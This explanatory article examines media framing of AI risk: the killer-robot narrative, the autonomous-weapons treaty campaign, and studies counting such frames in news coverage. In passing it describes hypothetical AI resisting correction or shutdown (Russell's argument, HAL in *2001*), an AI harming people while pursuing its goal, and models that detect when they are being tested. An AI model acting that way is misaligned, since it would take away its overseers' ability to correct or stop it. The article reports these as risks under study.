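# Media framing of AI risk and the killer-robot narrative

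## What "killer robot" means and what the researchers warn about

Media framing of AI risk is the way newspapers, broadcasters and websites present warnings that artificial intelligence could do serious harm. These range from drones that pick their own victims to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A recurring story in the coverage, often illustrated with a still from a film, is that machines grow clever, turn on people and destroy them. This is the killer-robot narrative, and some of the researchers whose work is presented this way strongly dislike it.

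The phrase "killer robot" has two meanings. Arms-control campaigners use it for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. Journalists also use it for what researchers call loss of control, the prospect that people could no longer correct or stop a future AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. Such a system need not be a weapon or a robot. The two problems need different remedies, because a treaty could outlaw a class of weapons but would not correct a badly chosen goal in a program running in a data centre.

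One person can have both worries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, has spent years on both. Around the time of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he told Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London, that he only gives interviews if the journalist first agrees "not to put a Terminator on it". Two years earlier, he had helped make a film about swarms of killer drones.

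### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report proposed a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or judge whether the harm to civilians outweighed the military gain, as the laws of war require. It also argued that because the weapons would lack compassion, an autocrat could use them against his own people, and that when one killed unlawfully, it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible.

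The weapon in this case does what its owners sent it to do, rather than rebelling against them. The concerns are how badly it judges and who answers for its actions. But the group knew what its title evoked. Steve Goose, its arms director, wanted action "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility". Many experts at the time thought full autonomy was 20 to 30 years away.

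The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013. Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator, and several member groups had already helped win bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013). That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms.

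The campaign's name had a drawback. Connolly, who worked at an arms-control centre and opposed unregulated weapons, argued in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI* that the campaign helped bring Hollywood's picture of the killer robot into international debate. The criticism seems fair, since the weapons closest to the definition are mostly drones.

The short film "Slaughterbots" was an attempt to change the popular image of robotic weapons. Gizmodo printed its makers' explanation that such weapons "usually conjure images of the Terminator", whereas real ones could be smaller, cheaper and more effective than any humanoid. The film opens with a fictional company launching a miniature drone that finds and kills people by itself. The drones then fall into the wrong hands, and someone uses them to assassinate politicians, activists and students. Cussins (2017) reported for the Future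 of Life Institute, in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, that Russell presented the film in November 2017 at a campaign event during the UN talks in Geneva. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had already gathered more than 20,000 signatures on a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, including those of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

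Fortson found it "a tad ironic" that the man behind this film should object to Terminators. This is less ironic than it seems, since the drones in "Slaughterbots" have no goals of their own and obey whoever owns them, and they are frightening because they are cheap. But the film made this point in the style of dystopian television, which made it easy to dismiss. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, written for the institute to launch a sequel, conceded that some critics had called the scenario unrealistic. In an interview for BBC's *Reith Lectures*, Russell recalled the Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissing it as science fiction. He added that by 2021 companies were starting to make and sell such weapons.

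### Where the UN talks stand

Thirteen years after those 117 states agreed to meet, there is still no treaty. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) sought negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia held that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as also reluctant.

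*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, it would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so his reading of Russian and American motives is partisan. However, the wording he describes matches the result. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it will be binding.

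The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Sources disagree on whether the weapons are already in use, and the answer also depends on what counts as autonomous. Campaigners told reporters that armies had tested or used them in Ukraine and Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, and added that they had not been widely rolled out.

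### The loss-of-control argument

The second meaning has no treaty process of its own, though it has begun to enter law. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and finds no common, clear definition of the term in either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could cover a brief incident at one company. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines the term much more narrowly. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026)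 cites it, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

Most of the people who press the argument belong to the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders, forums and institutes concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Versions vary. Russell's is among the plainest, and it goes roughly like this:

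1. Companies are trying to build AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, and then do it better. A system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work would be a superintelligence.
2. In the standard way of building AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the best way of meeting it.
3. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a fixed objective always leaves something out. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his family.
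4. A very capable system will find routes to its objective that its designers never thought to forbid. It will also have a reason to avoid correction, because a machine that someone has switched off does not meet its objective.
5. If the system can out-plan the people around it, they may get no second try. Russell calls this the gorilla problem: gorillas now have only the future that a cleverer species allows them.

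The argument depends most on its fourth step. Machines have always done unwanted things, and engineers have always fixed them. The argument ends in catastrophe only if the fixing fails, either because the system resists it or because the damage comes too fast. In one of Russell's examples of the second case, which Fortson reproduces, people ask an AI system to cure cancer. Within hours it has read the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to test the compounds.

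In the film *The Terminator*, as Reason's *The Terminator* summarises it, a military AI called Skynet becomes sentient, decides that humanity is a threat, and attacks with nuclear missiles and then with metal robots that can pass for human. Russell's cancer machine, by contrast, bears nobody any ill will and need not be conscious. He told Fortson that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give the money back because he would have no idea where to start. The machine doesn't need a body either. In another of his examples, an AI system sets out to de-acidify the oceans, and the chemical reaction it devises uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

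Russell also expects AI to advance steadily, unlike in the film, rather than people discovering one morning that a machine is running the world. He told the BBC that people should fear AI the way they fear, or ought to fear, climate change, not wake up worried that their laptop is a murderer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) departs further from the film, arguing that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it, in which case there is no enemy.

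A journalist who compares AI risk to Skynet gets the motive and the robot bodies wrong, but researchers do warn about a similar outcome, in which people build something that outmatches them and cannot turn it off.

### The main objection

The most important objection is that the later steps are conjecture. Skeptics used to dispute an earlier step too. When Fortson met Russell, most computer scientists scoffed at the idea of general-purpose machine intelligence, and they had a case. Fortson describes a contest in which an AI system for reading contracts found 94% of the faulty passages in 26 seconds, while five experienced lawyers found 85% and took an average of 92 minutes, but the system could do nothing else. That earlier objection is much weaker now that a single model can read contracts, write software and answer questions about medicine.

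It remains uncertain whether capable systems will pursue unintended goals and resist correction, and whether they could succeed outside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that abilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. But it finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into loss of control. Step 2 is also disputed, including by Russell. He wants engineers to drop fixed objectives and build machines that start out unsure what people want, then keep asking and watching. If this works, the danger comes from one way of building AI, not from AI in general.

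Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community, who are concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, have a separate complaint. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes one of them, Giada Pistilli, who wrote that dwelling on "sci-fi issues" feeds a collective panic while people neglect the actual risks. This argument is about where attention should go, so it could be right even if all five steps hold.

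### The fiction that journalists draw on

The killer-robot narrative draws on a small stock of stories. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living creature, abandons it, and suffers its revenge. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills members of the crew who plan to disconnect it. *The Terminator* followed in 1984. Researchers have drawn on fiction too. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he wrote about machines taking control, although the machines in the novel never do so.

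HAL is the closest of these to the loss-of-control argument. It has no humanoid body, speaks calmly, and acts to prevent its own shutdown. Yet the press illustrates stories about AI with the Terminator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in 2023 that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". Russell's rule did little to prevent such coverage of his own work. Fortson ended his piece by noting that a recent review of *Human Compatible* had appeared beside a picture of a Terminator robot, and Leszkiewicz introduced Russell's 2021 BBC Reith Lectures in the New Statesman as a chance to contemplate extinction "by robot overlords".

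One reason may be that Skynet fits both meanings of "killer robot". It is a military system that escapes its makers and then builds armed machines to hunt people. The film can therefore illustrate either subject, and it makes the two look like one. In November 2012, the month of *Losing Humanity*, British newspapers were already mentioning it in coverage of a planned Cambridge centre on extinction risks. US defence leaders have referred to it too. Reynolds recounts that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", and that the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, wondered what America should do if its competitors "go to Terminators". Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes the scholars Watts and Bode, who call references to the franchise "ubiquitous" in the study and popular imagination of autonomous weapons.

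### Framing and agenda-setting

In the study of news, framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that a particular reading stands out. It doesn't require any false statements. Coverage of the Geneva decision of November 2026 is a good example, because everyone was describing the same short text. The Associated Press reported in its headline that nations had agreed to more talks without a firm commitment. Løvold's headline was that Russia and the United States had blocked legal rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the decision a "significant step forward". Someone who read only one of these accounts would learn mainly about the delay, the countries blamed, or the progress.

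Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which subjects the public thinks important, regardless of its opinions about them. The film "Slaughterbots" may be an example involving AI. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, credited the film with a vast amount of media coverage and with discussions at major think tanks. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) reported over 70 million views. Both claims come from organisations that wanted the film to get attention, and even if they are right, they show only how much attention it got. To test for agenda-setting, researchers would have to ask people before and after the film's release to rank the problems facing the world, and see whether autonomous weapons had moved up the list.

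## How often the press tells the killer-robot story

The killer-robot narrative is rare in written news about AI. The largest count of anything close to it found it in about one in 260 AI articles between 2012 and 2020. In a later sample of articles that reported some harm from AI, about one in 14 mentioned extinction or loss of control, far fewer than mentioned jobs or political manipulation.

These figures come from content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of themes, sources or frames in a body of texts. They leave out pictures, so they would not include a sober article illustrated with one of the Terminator photos that Sam Altman complained about.

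### How researchers count a frame

To count how often the press uses the frame, researchers first build a corpus by choosing outlets and a span of years and collecting every article that contains certain words. They then need a rule for deciding which of those articles use the frame. They can search for telltale phrases, which takes little effort and works on millions of articles but misses context. They can train people to read each article against a written codebook, which captures context but usually limits the sample to hundreds or a few thousand articles. Or they can use software to sort the articles, which in some recent studies means giving a language model the categories and asking it to choose among them.

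Any such rule makes two kinds of error, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the frame, and recall is the share of texts containing the frame that the rule flags. Researchers who use human coders also report reliability, which is how closely coders working separately agree. The usual statistics, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, are 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. But coders can agree perfectly on a badly defined category, so a high figure doesn't show that they counted the right thing.

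An early study of The New York Times shows how much a count of AI fears depends on how many readers must agree that a fear is present. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI from more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles, dating from January 1986 to mid-2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and ticked any hopes or fears they found. Fast and Horvitz then checked the ticks for one fear, military uses of AI. Requiring two ticks flagged no paragraphs wrongly but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Accepting one tick caught every case that any worker had noticed, but about a fifth of the flagged paragraphs were wrong. Fast and Horvitz accepted one tick because many fears were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to count. Their figures for rare fears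 are therefore probably somewhat too high.

Fast and Horvitz counted loss of control, with Skynet and the robot film *Ex Machina* as examples, separately from robotic soldiers and killer drones. They found 231 mentions of loss of control over 30 years, in about 3% of the paragraphs. The share of AI articles mentioning it more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but from a low base, and the average over the whole period was fewer than eight mentions a year. Coverage overall did not become correspondingly more pessimistic, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the period.

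### The Georgetown count

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, measured how often US news articles about AI used four frames, including one called "Killer Robots". For their report, *Contending Frames*, they searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and searched those for phrases typical of each frame.

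| Frame | What it describes | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI as a race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI generating enormous wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose and attack targets unsupervised | 480 | 0.2% |

Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, used any of the four frames (those that used two count twice in the table). The killer-robots frame appeared in about 0.4% of AI articles over the whole period. Most of the remaining articles reported on the finances of AI companies, advertised a product or mentioned AI in passing, with little discussion of what AI means for the world.

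The 0.4% is low partly because 43% of the AI articles in the database came from three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, and companies seldom issue press releases about killer robots. Excluding those services raises the share to about 0.6%. The share was far higher at The New York Times, where the frame appeared in roughly 3% of AI articles and was more common than any of the other three frames. The paper published 121 of the 480 killer-robot articles, a quarter of the total, but only about 3% of all the AI articles in the database. The database does not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal, so it is unclear from this count whether other leading papers were similar.

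The killer-robot frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues note that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active that year, and they suggest that "Slaughterbots" may explain a smaller rise in 2017. By 2020 the killer-robot frame had become the least common of the four, even though the search found 96 such articles that year, twice the yearly average for the previous eight. Its share fell because other writing about AI grew much faster, though the range of outlets in the database also changed over time.

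### What the search terms mixed together

The Georgetown researchers define the killer-robots frame as being about lethal autonomous weapons, but their search terms were broader. Some, such as "slaughterbots" and "laws of war", belong to the weapons debate. But the list also included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control", so an article about a superintelligence wiping out humanity would qualify even if it never mentioned a weapon. Other terms are specific to neither subject. For example, the search matched the word "ban" near a mention of AI, which would include an article about a city banning AI facial recognition.

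Imbrie and colleagues dropped "terminator" from their list of search terms because it brought in too many irrelevant articles. The word still appeared in 71 of the 480 articles, or 15%. The search would miss an article that retold the film's plot without using a listed term, but it would include a dry report on a UN meeting that used one. The 480 articles therefore don't measure the killer-robot narrative, and they are not a clean measure of the weapons debate.

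This makes the 2015 peak hard to interpret, since it may reflect the weapons campaign, warnings about superintelligence, or both. These articles name Elon Musk more often than anyone else, but his prominence fits either explanation, because he signed that year's open letter against autonomous weapons and has also warned that AI could destroy humanity.

The total may also be too low. When the Georgetown team read 250 of the articles in which the search had found no frame, they judged that six should have been counted. At that rate, the search missed about 2,900 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as it found. The team gave no breakdown by frame, so the number of missed killer-robot articles could be anywhere from none to more than a thousand.

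Some of the mixing was already in the journalism. Imbrie and colleagues illustrated the frame with a 2017 CNN story headlined "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots". The general, Paul Selva, had spoken of a "Terminator conundrum" the year before. He was defending the rules of war, which are part of the weapons debate, but he did so by warning of "a set of robots that we don't know how to control".

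A study that began without any list of frames gives a further hint of this. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, ran software over 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024. The software places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, then picks out clusters that a reader can recognise as topics. One newspaper cluster, which they labelled "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk), had "doomsday", "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop" among its five closest terms. Posts from verified Twitter accounts, analysed the same way, produced two separate clusters, one about AI taking over and wiping people out and the other about killer robots, Putin and the Pentagon.

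So newspapers may have combined two subjects that people on Twitter discussed separately. The evidence is thin, though, because two of the five newspaper terms, "our everyday" and "originally appeared", look like stray text from web pages, and the researchers published only a selection of their clusters.

### Cheerful, then disappointed

The other studies of this period focus more on tone than on killer robots. By 2023, Brause and colleagues had reviewed 30 of them in a handbook chapter. Most found that coverage was positive overall, according to the survey of earlier work in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024).

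Two studies found signs that coverage of AI was becoming more negative. Chuan and colleagues found that the proportion of negative coverage in American newspapers grew as coverage increased, according to *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025). Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years and found that the tone became slightly more negative. They used software that groups articles by vocabulary and scores their tone from lists of positive and negative words. This method suits a large sample, but it can't distinguish an article about AI causing a disaster from one about AI predicting a disaster.

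*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, with intercoder reliability (alpha) generally above 0.80. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks in 37%. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. A New York Times article on what had become of Watson, the IBM system once known for its technical brilliance, was typical of this mood.

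Vicsek and colleagues found that very little of this coverage was apocalyptic, even in the Washington Post, the most critical of the three papers. About 9% of the articles mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running away from its makers, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually only when someone was criticising them as hype. There were exceptions, such as a Post columnist who wondered in June 2022 whether people had "spawned something we cannot govern", after a Google engineer said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

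It was an unusual year. AI coverage in these papers had peaked in 2019 and then fallen, and ChatGPT was still months away.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with articles from the six months after. They used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold (the paper's abstract says tenfold).

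The researchers used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. Linguists also call these situations frames, but they are different from the slant of a story. After the launch, the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase could be because the average article mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave the software more sentences to label, since it read only those that mentioned AI. However, danger labels also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which more mentions alone would not cause. Labels for warnings became about three times as common.

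A danger label does not show what the danger is or whether AI is causing it. A sentence about AI catching fraudsters would get one too. The best evidence that coverage became more alarmed comes from two people who read 400 of the labelled sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%.

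The increase is weaker evidence for the killer-robot narrative. Much of it came from particular misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. The rest came largely from sentences that mentioned broad or unspecified threats, which rose from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Those sentences might include fears of extinction, but they might also include passing references to "the dangers of AI". Sentences that cast AI as thinking, knowing or speaking fell slightly, from 3.2% to 2.3%. If journalists had turned to stories about machines with minds of their own, that figure would probably have risen.

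The best figure for coverage of extinction itself comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The study collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list and categorize the harms each article reported. The model found harms in 16,312 articles. The table shows how many of those articles included each type of harm, and an article could include several.

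| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These numbers are rough. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. The model did much worse on the same harms, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases. Even if the existential figure is off by a few points, it is still well below the figures for jobs and rights.

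Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion study of six countries by the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found a similar contrast within the United States. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets concentrated on ordinary unreliability, such as how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards. This is a little surprising, because people often associate worry about technology companies with the left, and the researchers did not try to explain it.

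### Who speaks, and how the tone follows

Journalists usually voice the frames in AI news themselves. Zai and colleagues had 11 trained coders read articles from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries (Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States), published in the two years before ChatGPT. In the 1,588 articles that offered some interpretation of AI, the coders noted each interpretation and who made it. Agreement between coders was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.7.

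Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations. People from business supplied 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Interest groups, which would include the weapons campaigners, hardly featured.

The researchers also ran software over the same articles and got very different results. Politicians were the leading voices, with 33%, and journalists had only 15%. The software counted names that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not those people were expressing a view of AI. It probably missed most of the journalists because reporters seldom name themselves. The hand coding is the better guide here, and the gap is a reason for caution when a claim about who dominates AI news rests on software alone.

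One interpretation the coders looked for was "boon and bane", Zai and colleagues' term for presenting AI as either salvation or apocalypse. In the newspapers of 2020 to 2022, politicians and business people leaned furthest towards salvation. Scientists who spoke in these terms also predicted salvation more often than apocalypse. The more pessimistic statements came from civil society, meaning interest groups, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science.

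The press gave most of its attention to a few scientists. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and others of AI experts in 30 years of British and American news. The ten most cited scholars took up 70% of the space, and women made up only 6% of the experts. The writers were also a small group. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample. Because so few people write the articles or are quoted in them, the coverage could visibly change if one or two of them changed their minds.

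In the three US dailies, tone closely follows the choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people cited in an article had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as its developers, sellers or the university researchers behind it.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
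| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Of the articles that cited politicians, 63% were mainly about costs, as were 56% of those that cited former employees of technology companies. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

These figures do not prove that sources determine tone, because a story's subject may explain both. A reporter investigating a biased algorithm will look for critics, while one covering a product launch will ring the company. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves, which is why The New York Times still emphasised the drawbacks in 38% of cases when it cited only people with a stake. The figure for The Wall Street Journal was 7%.

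### Why the studies seem to disagree

These studies disagree about whether the press has hyped AI, been cautious about it or become alarmist. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things and divided them by different totals.

| Study | Period | Share of what? | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | Paragraphs on AI in one newspaper | People losing control of AI | About 3% |
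| Imbrie and colleagues | 2012–2020 | All articles mentioning AI, including press releases | Autonomous weapons, plus some terms for extinction | 0.4% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Articles mainly about AI in three US dailies | A threat to humanity's existence | "A few" of 208 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Articles mentioning AI on free news sites | Any language of danger | 38%, then 45% |
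| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022–2024 | Articles reporting harm from AI | Extinction or loss of control | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries (US figure) | 2022–2024 | Articles reporting harm from AI | Any failure or limitation of AI systems, including extinction | 20% |

The choice of denominator can more than double a result. The 7% in the 27-country study is a share of only the articles that report harm. As a share of all the AI articles in the sample, it is about 2.8%.

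Definitions matter at least as much, as the two studies by Allaham and colleagues show. Both cover the same months and use the same news database and language model. In the 27-country study, existential risk appears in 6.7% of the North American articles that report harm. In the six-country study, "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appears in 20% of the American ones. The second figure is so much higher because the category includes chatbot mistakes as well as human extinction. The model sorted articles into this category almost flawlessly, so the accuracy check did not reveal that the category combined two very different things.

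Scholars also define "hype" differently. Vicsek and colleagues require both rising coverage and extravagant promises, and they found few such promises in the year they studied. Other scholars also count extravagant fears as hype. By their definition, press coverage could be full of hype even if almost none of it were favorable to AI.

The studies also sampled different outlets. Vicsek and colleagues read three expensive American dailies. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, and Allaham and colleagues could not collect paywalled articles. ChatGPT may therefore not explain all of the difference between the calm coverage in the dailies of 2021 and the anxious coverage on the free sites of 2023. The rise that Ryazanov and colleagues found is more trustworthy because they used the same list of sites before and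 after ChatGPT's launch, although a few of those sites had published almost nothing about AI before it.

None of these counts goes beyond October 2024, so they cannot show whether the wave of warnings in September 2026 made the killer-robot narrative more common. Studies of this kind tend to appear years after the coverage they examine. The study of the three dailies, published in January 2026, covers articles from 2021 and 2022, and the cluster analysis by Anthis and colleagues, published in October 2026, stops in mid-2024.

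## How an announcement becomes a killer-robot headline

A press release from November 2012 is a good case study of how a killer robot gets into a news story that began without one, because many versions of the story survive and it is easy to see who copied from whom. In the release, the University of Cambridge publicised plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which would look at several ways technology might wipe out humanity. By the next day, the BBC was reporting that researchers would study the risk of a "robot uprising".

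### What Cambridge announced

The centre's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist and former Royal Society president Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* dates the centre's website to June 2012, so the centre had been public for five months before most newspapers noticed it. An employee of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group with similar concerns, called the November publicity a deliberate "media splash" in the LessWrong forum thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*.

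The University of Cambridge's own text, titled "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future", listed the dangers as developments in biotechnology and nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". AI came last in that list but dominated the rest of the text, and no plague or climate disaster got similar treatment. The "last invention" was the "ultra-intelligent machine" that the mathematician Jack Good had predicted in 1965, and the text mentioned that Good went on to advise Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Price warned of a possible "Pandora's box" moment and recalled Tallinn telling him that, in pessimistic moments, he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

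Reporters who focused on AI were therefore following the university's lead, but its announcement never uses the word "robot" or mentions an uprising. Price, like Russell after him, compared humanity's position to that of gorillas. He said gorillas are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, not because anyone is hostile to them.

### From wire story to headline

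The Associated Press sent out its story on Sunday 25 November. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, began by asking whether computers could become cleverer than humans and take over the world, and mentioned HAL. She left out biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, but kept two remarks by Price that much of the later coverage drew on. He said that people could end up powerless against "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", and that because nobody knows how serious the risks are, or how soon they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous".

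The biggest changes came in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*. Besides the headline, the BBC added a photograph of the Terminator, a caption explaining that in the film "the machines start to turn on the humans", and a short account of Skynet. It also added robots rising up to Price's second remark, reporting that the scientists thought it "dangerous", Price's word, to brush aside worries about such an uprising.

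The article listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change as the dangers the centre would study, but left out AI, the subject of its headline. Price's remark that the machines would not be malicious appeared in the second-to-last sentence. Readers who got that far could have worked out that the headline and caption were wrong.

Other sites then rewrote the BBC's story. TNW's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012), which credited the BBC, said the centre would study robots taking over "Terminator style" and brought in "evil machines", although it added that the risks need not be as theatrical as Skynet. The BBC's reporter had introduced Price's first remark with a paraphrase about robots and computers becoming smarter than humans. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012)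 moved the opening quotation mark, so that Price seemed to have talked about robots himself. It introduced the quotation by saying that people need to worry about more than "just a malicious threat". Price had denied that the machines would be malicious, but after three rounds of rewriting he seemed to be warning about both malicious and indifferent machines.

A jokey headline did not always mean a worse article. The technology site The Register, which the LessWrong thread quotes at length, announced the "RISE of the MACHINES" but listed the full range of risks and distinguished evil AI from AI that is "just misguidedly deadly". Gizmodo's headline, *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*, combined a joke about robots with Price's main point. New Scientist was more sober. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed "robots that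 escape our control" alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change.

One LessWrong commenter counted 16 of the stories. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the Terminator in the text. Only New Scientist's had no such picture and no reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Forum members had happened to come across these 16, out of 119 sources then listed on Google News, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. One of the 16 was a Guardian article that Rees wrote himself. It contained no science fiction and said more about the other risks, but the newspaper still put the Terminator in the header.

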